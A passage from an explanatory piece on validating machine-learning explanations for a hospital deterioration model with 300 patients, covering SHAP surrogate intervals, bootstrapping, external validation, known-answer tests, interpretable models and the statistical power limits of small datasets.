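Kim and colleagues also give intervals for the weights in their linear surrogate. These intervals are conditional on the features that SHAP selected, so they do not account for the possibility that SHAP would select different features in another sample. The intervals also describe the fitted model rather than the patients.

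A model can rely on a feature even when the feature's coefficient in a straight-line summary has a narrow interval around zero. Suppose predicted risk rises when body temperature is very high or very low. The two effects can cancel in the summary, giving temperature a coefficient of zero even though it has the highest SHAP importance. The analyst should therefore check the summary's fidelity to the model before interpreting its coefficients.

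For a claim about patients, repeating every step, from feature selection to explanation, on each bootstrap sample would give a more realistic interval. The interval would be much wider, but its centre would still reflect any coincidences in the original data.

### New patients, known answers and experiments

The link between weekend admission and deterioration needs to be tested on patients from a second hospital. If the two are unrelated, a sample of 300 patients there has a 2.5 per cent chance of showing a significant correlation in the same direction as the original one. If the true correlation is 0.2, the chance is more than 90 per cent. The analyst should choose the feature and the direction beforehand, because searching all 40 features again would create new coincidences.

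Data from a second hospital can also expose a shortcut, unless both hospitals share it, as happened with the position of patients in the COVID-19 X-rays. If the pattern does not appear in the second hospital's data, the result is harder to interpret, because the original pattern may have been a coincidence or the first hospital may really have worse weekend care.

The analyst can also test the whole procedure on data with a known answer, for example by keeping the real features of the 300 patients but generating artificial outcomes from a rule that uses only lactate and blood pressure. Repeating the analysis on 100 sets of artificial outcomes would show how often some other feature ranks above those two. Using the real features preserves the correlations between them, which purely artificial data may not.

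If the analyst's rule simply adds two effects together, however, a method that passes the test may still fail on an illness with complicated interactions. Haufe and colleagues regard such benchmarks as partial validation, most useful for finding methods that fail. Testing against known answers is still better than relying on expert opinion alone, because an expert may reject a correct explanation that reveals something new.

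An analyst can test a claim about the model by changing the suspected feature and running the model again, as researchers did with the tags and markers on X-rays. This is the most direct check, though the altered record must still describe a possible patient. Testing a claim about treatment requires changing the feature in real patients, ideally in a randomised trial.

Trials that test which of two features matters more need more patients when the features are correlated. Suppose doctors want to compare lactate and base deficit, but any treatment that lowers lactate by one unit also lowers base deficit by 0.9. The two hypotheses would then predict effects that differ by only a tenth as much as if the treatment changed lactate alone. The required number of patients is inversely proportional to the square of that difference, so the trial would need about 100 times as many.

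### Models simple enough to read

The hospital could avoid many of these tests by using a model that people can read directly, such as a short scoring table or a logistic regression with a few features. Such a model needs no surrogate, reference patients or sampled orders. Rudin recommends this approach for high-stakes decisions.

The evidence is mixed on the usual objection to simple models, that they are less accurate. On the shipping data, a random forest was significantly better than logistic regression, though all six models were within 3.5 percentage points of one another. In the civil-war studies, the advantage of complex models disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage. These are only two cases, and complex models clearly do better at recognising images and processing text.

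With data on 300 patients, the hospital would struggle to measure any accuracy lost by using the simple model. By Varoquaux's estimate, the measured accuracy would have a margin of error of about 6 points, which is larger than the gap between the best and worst shipping models. The hospital would find it hard to justify a complex model for such a small gain, but it also couldn't prove that the simple model was equally good.

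A more serious objection is that a readable model can still mislead. Its weights change with the sample, and in the earlier regression on 300 patients, lactate and base deficit came out in the wrong order about 22 per cent of the time. Lasso can make the problem worse by keeping one of two correlated features and giving the other a weight of exactly zero. A doctor who saw lactate but not base deficit in the model could reasonably but wrongly conclude that base deficit does not matter.

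Readable models also give weight to suppressor variables, as the earlier linear examples did. Haufe and colleagues say the same applies to generalised additive models, which sum a separate curve for each feature. They accept that a model with few features is easier to investigate because it has fewer weights to check, but any of those weights could belong to a suppressor.

A readable model therefore removes the risk that an explanation misdescribes the model, but the model itself can be wrong about the world. That is a good reason for the hospital to start with one, though the analyst would still need to resample the patients, correct for the number of features and test the model elsewhere.

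### What a small dataset cannot supply

Tests that reduce false positives also make real effects harder to find. Suppose one of the hospital's 40 features has a true correlation of 0.1 with deterioration. With 300 patients and a Bonferroni correction, it would pass only about 7 per cent of the time. The hospital would need about 1,650 patients to detect it 80 per cent of the time. A looser threshold would detect it more often but also produce more false positives.

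A dataset also cannot provide evidence about kinds of patients it does not contain. If none of the 300 patients had both kidney disease and high lactate, any prediction for a patient with both is a guess based on patients without that combination. Retrained models may all make the same guess, so their agreement does not make it reliable.

No analysis can separate two features that always occur together, such as the disease and the round marker in the example of the two X-ray hospitals. A few hundred images of ill patients from hospital B would help more than another 50,000 from hospital A.
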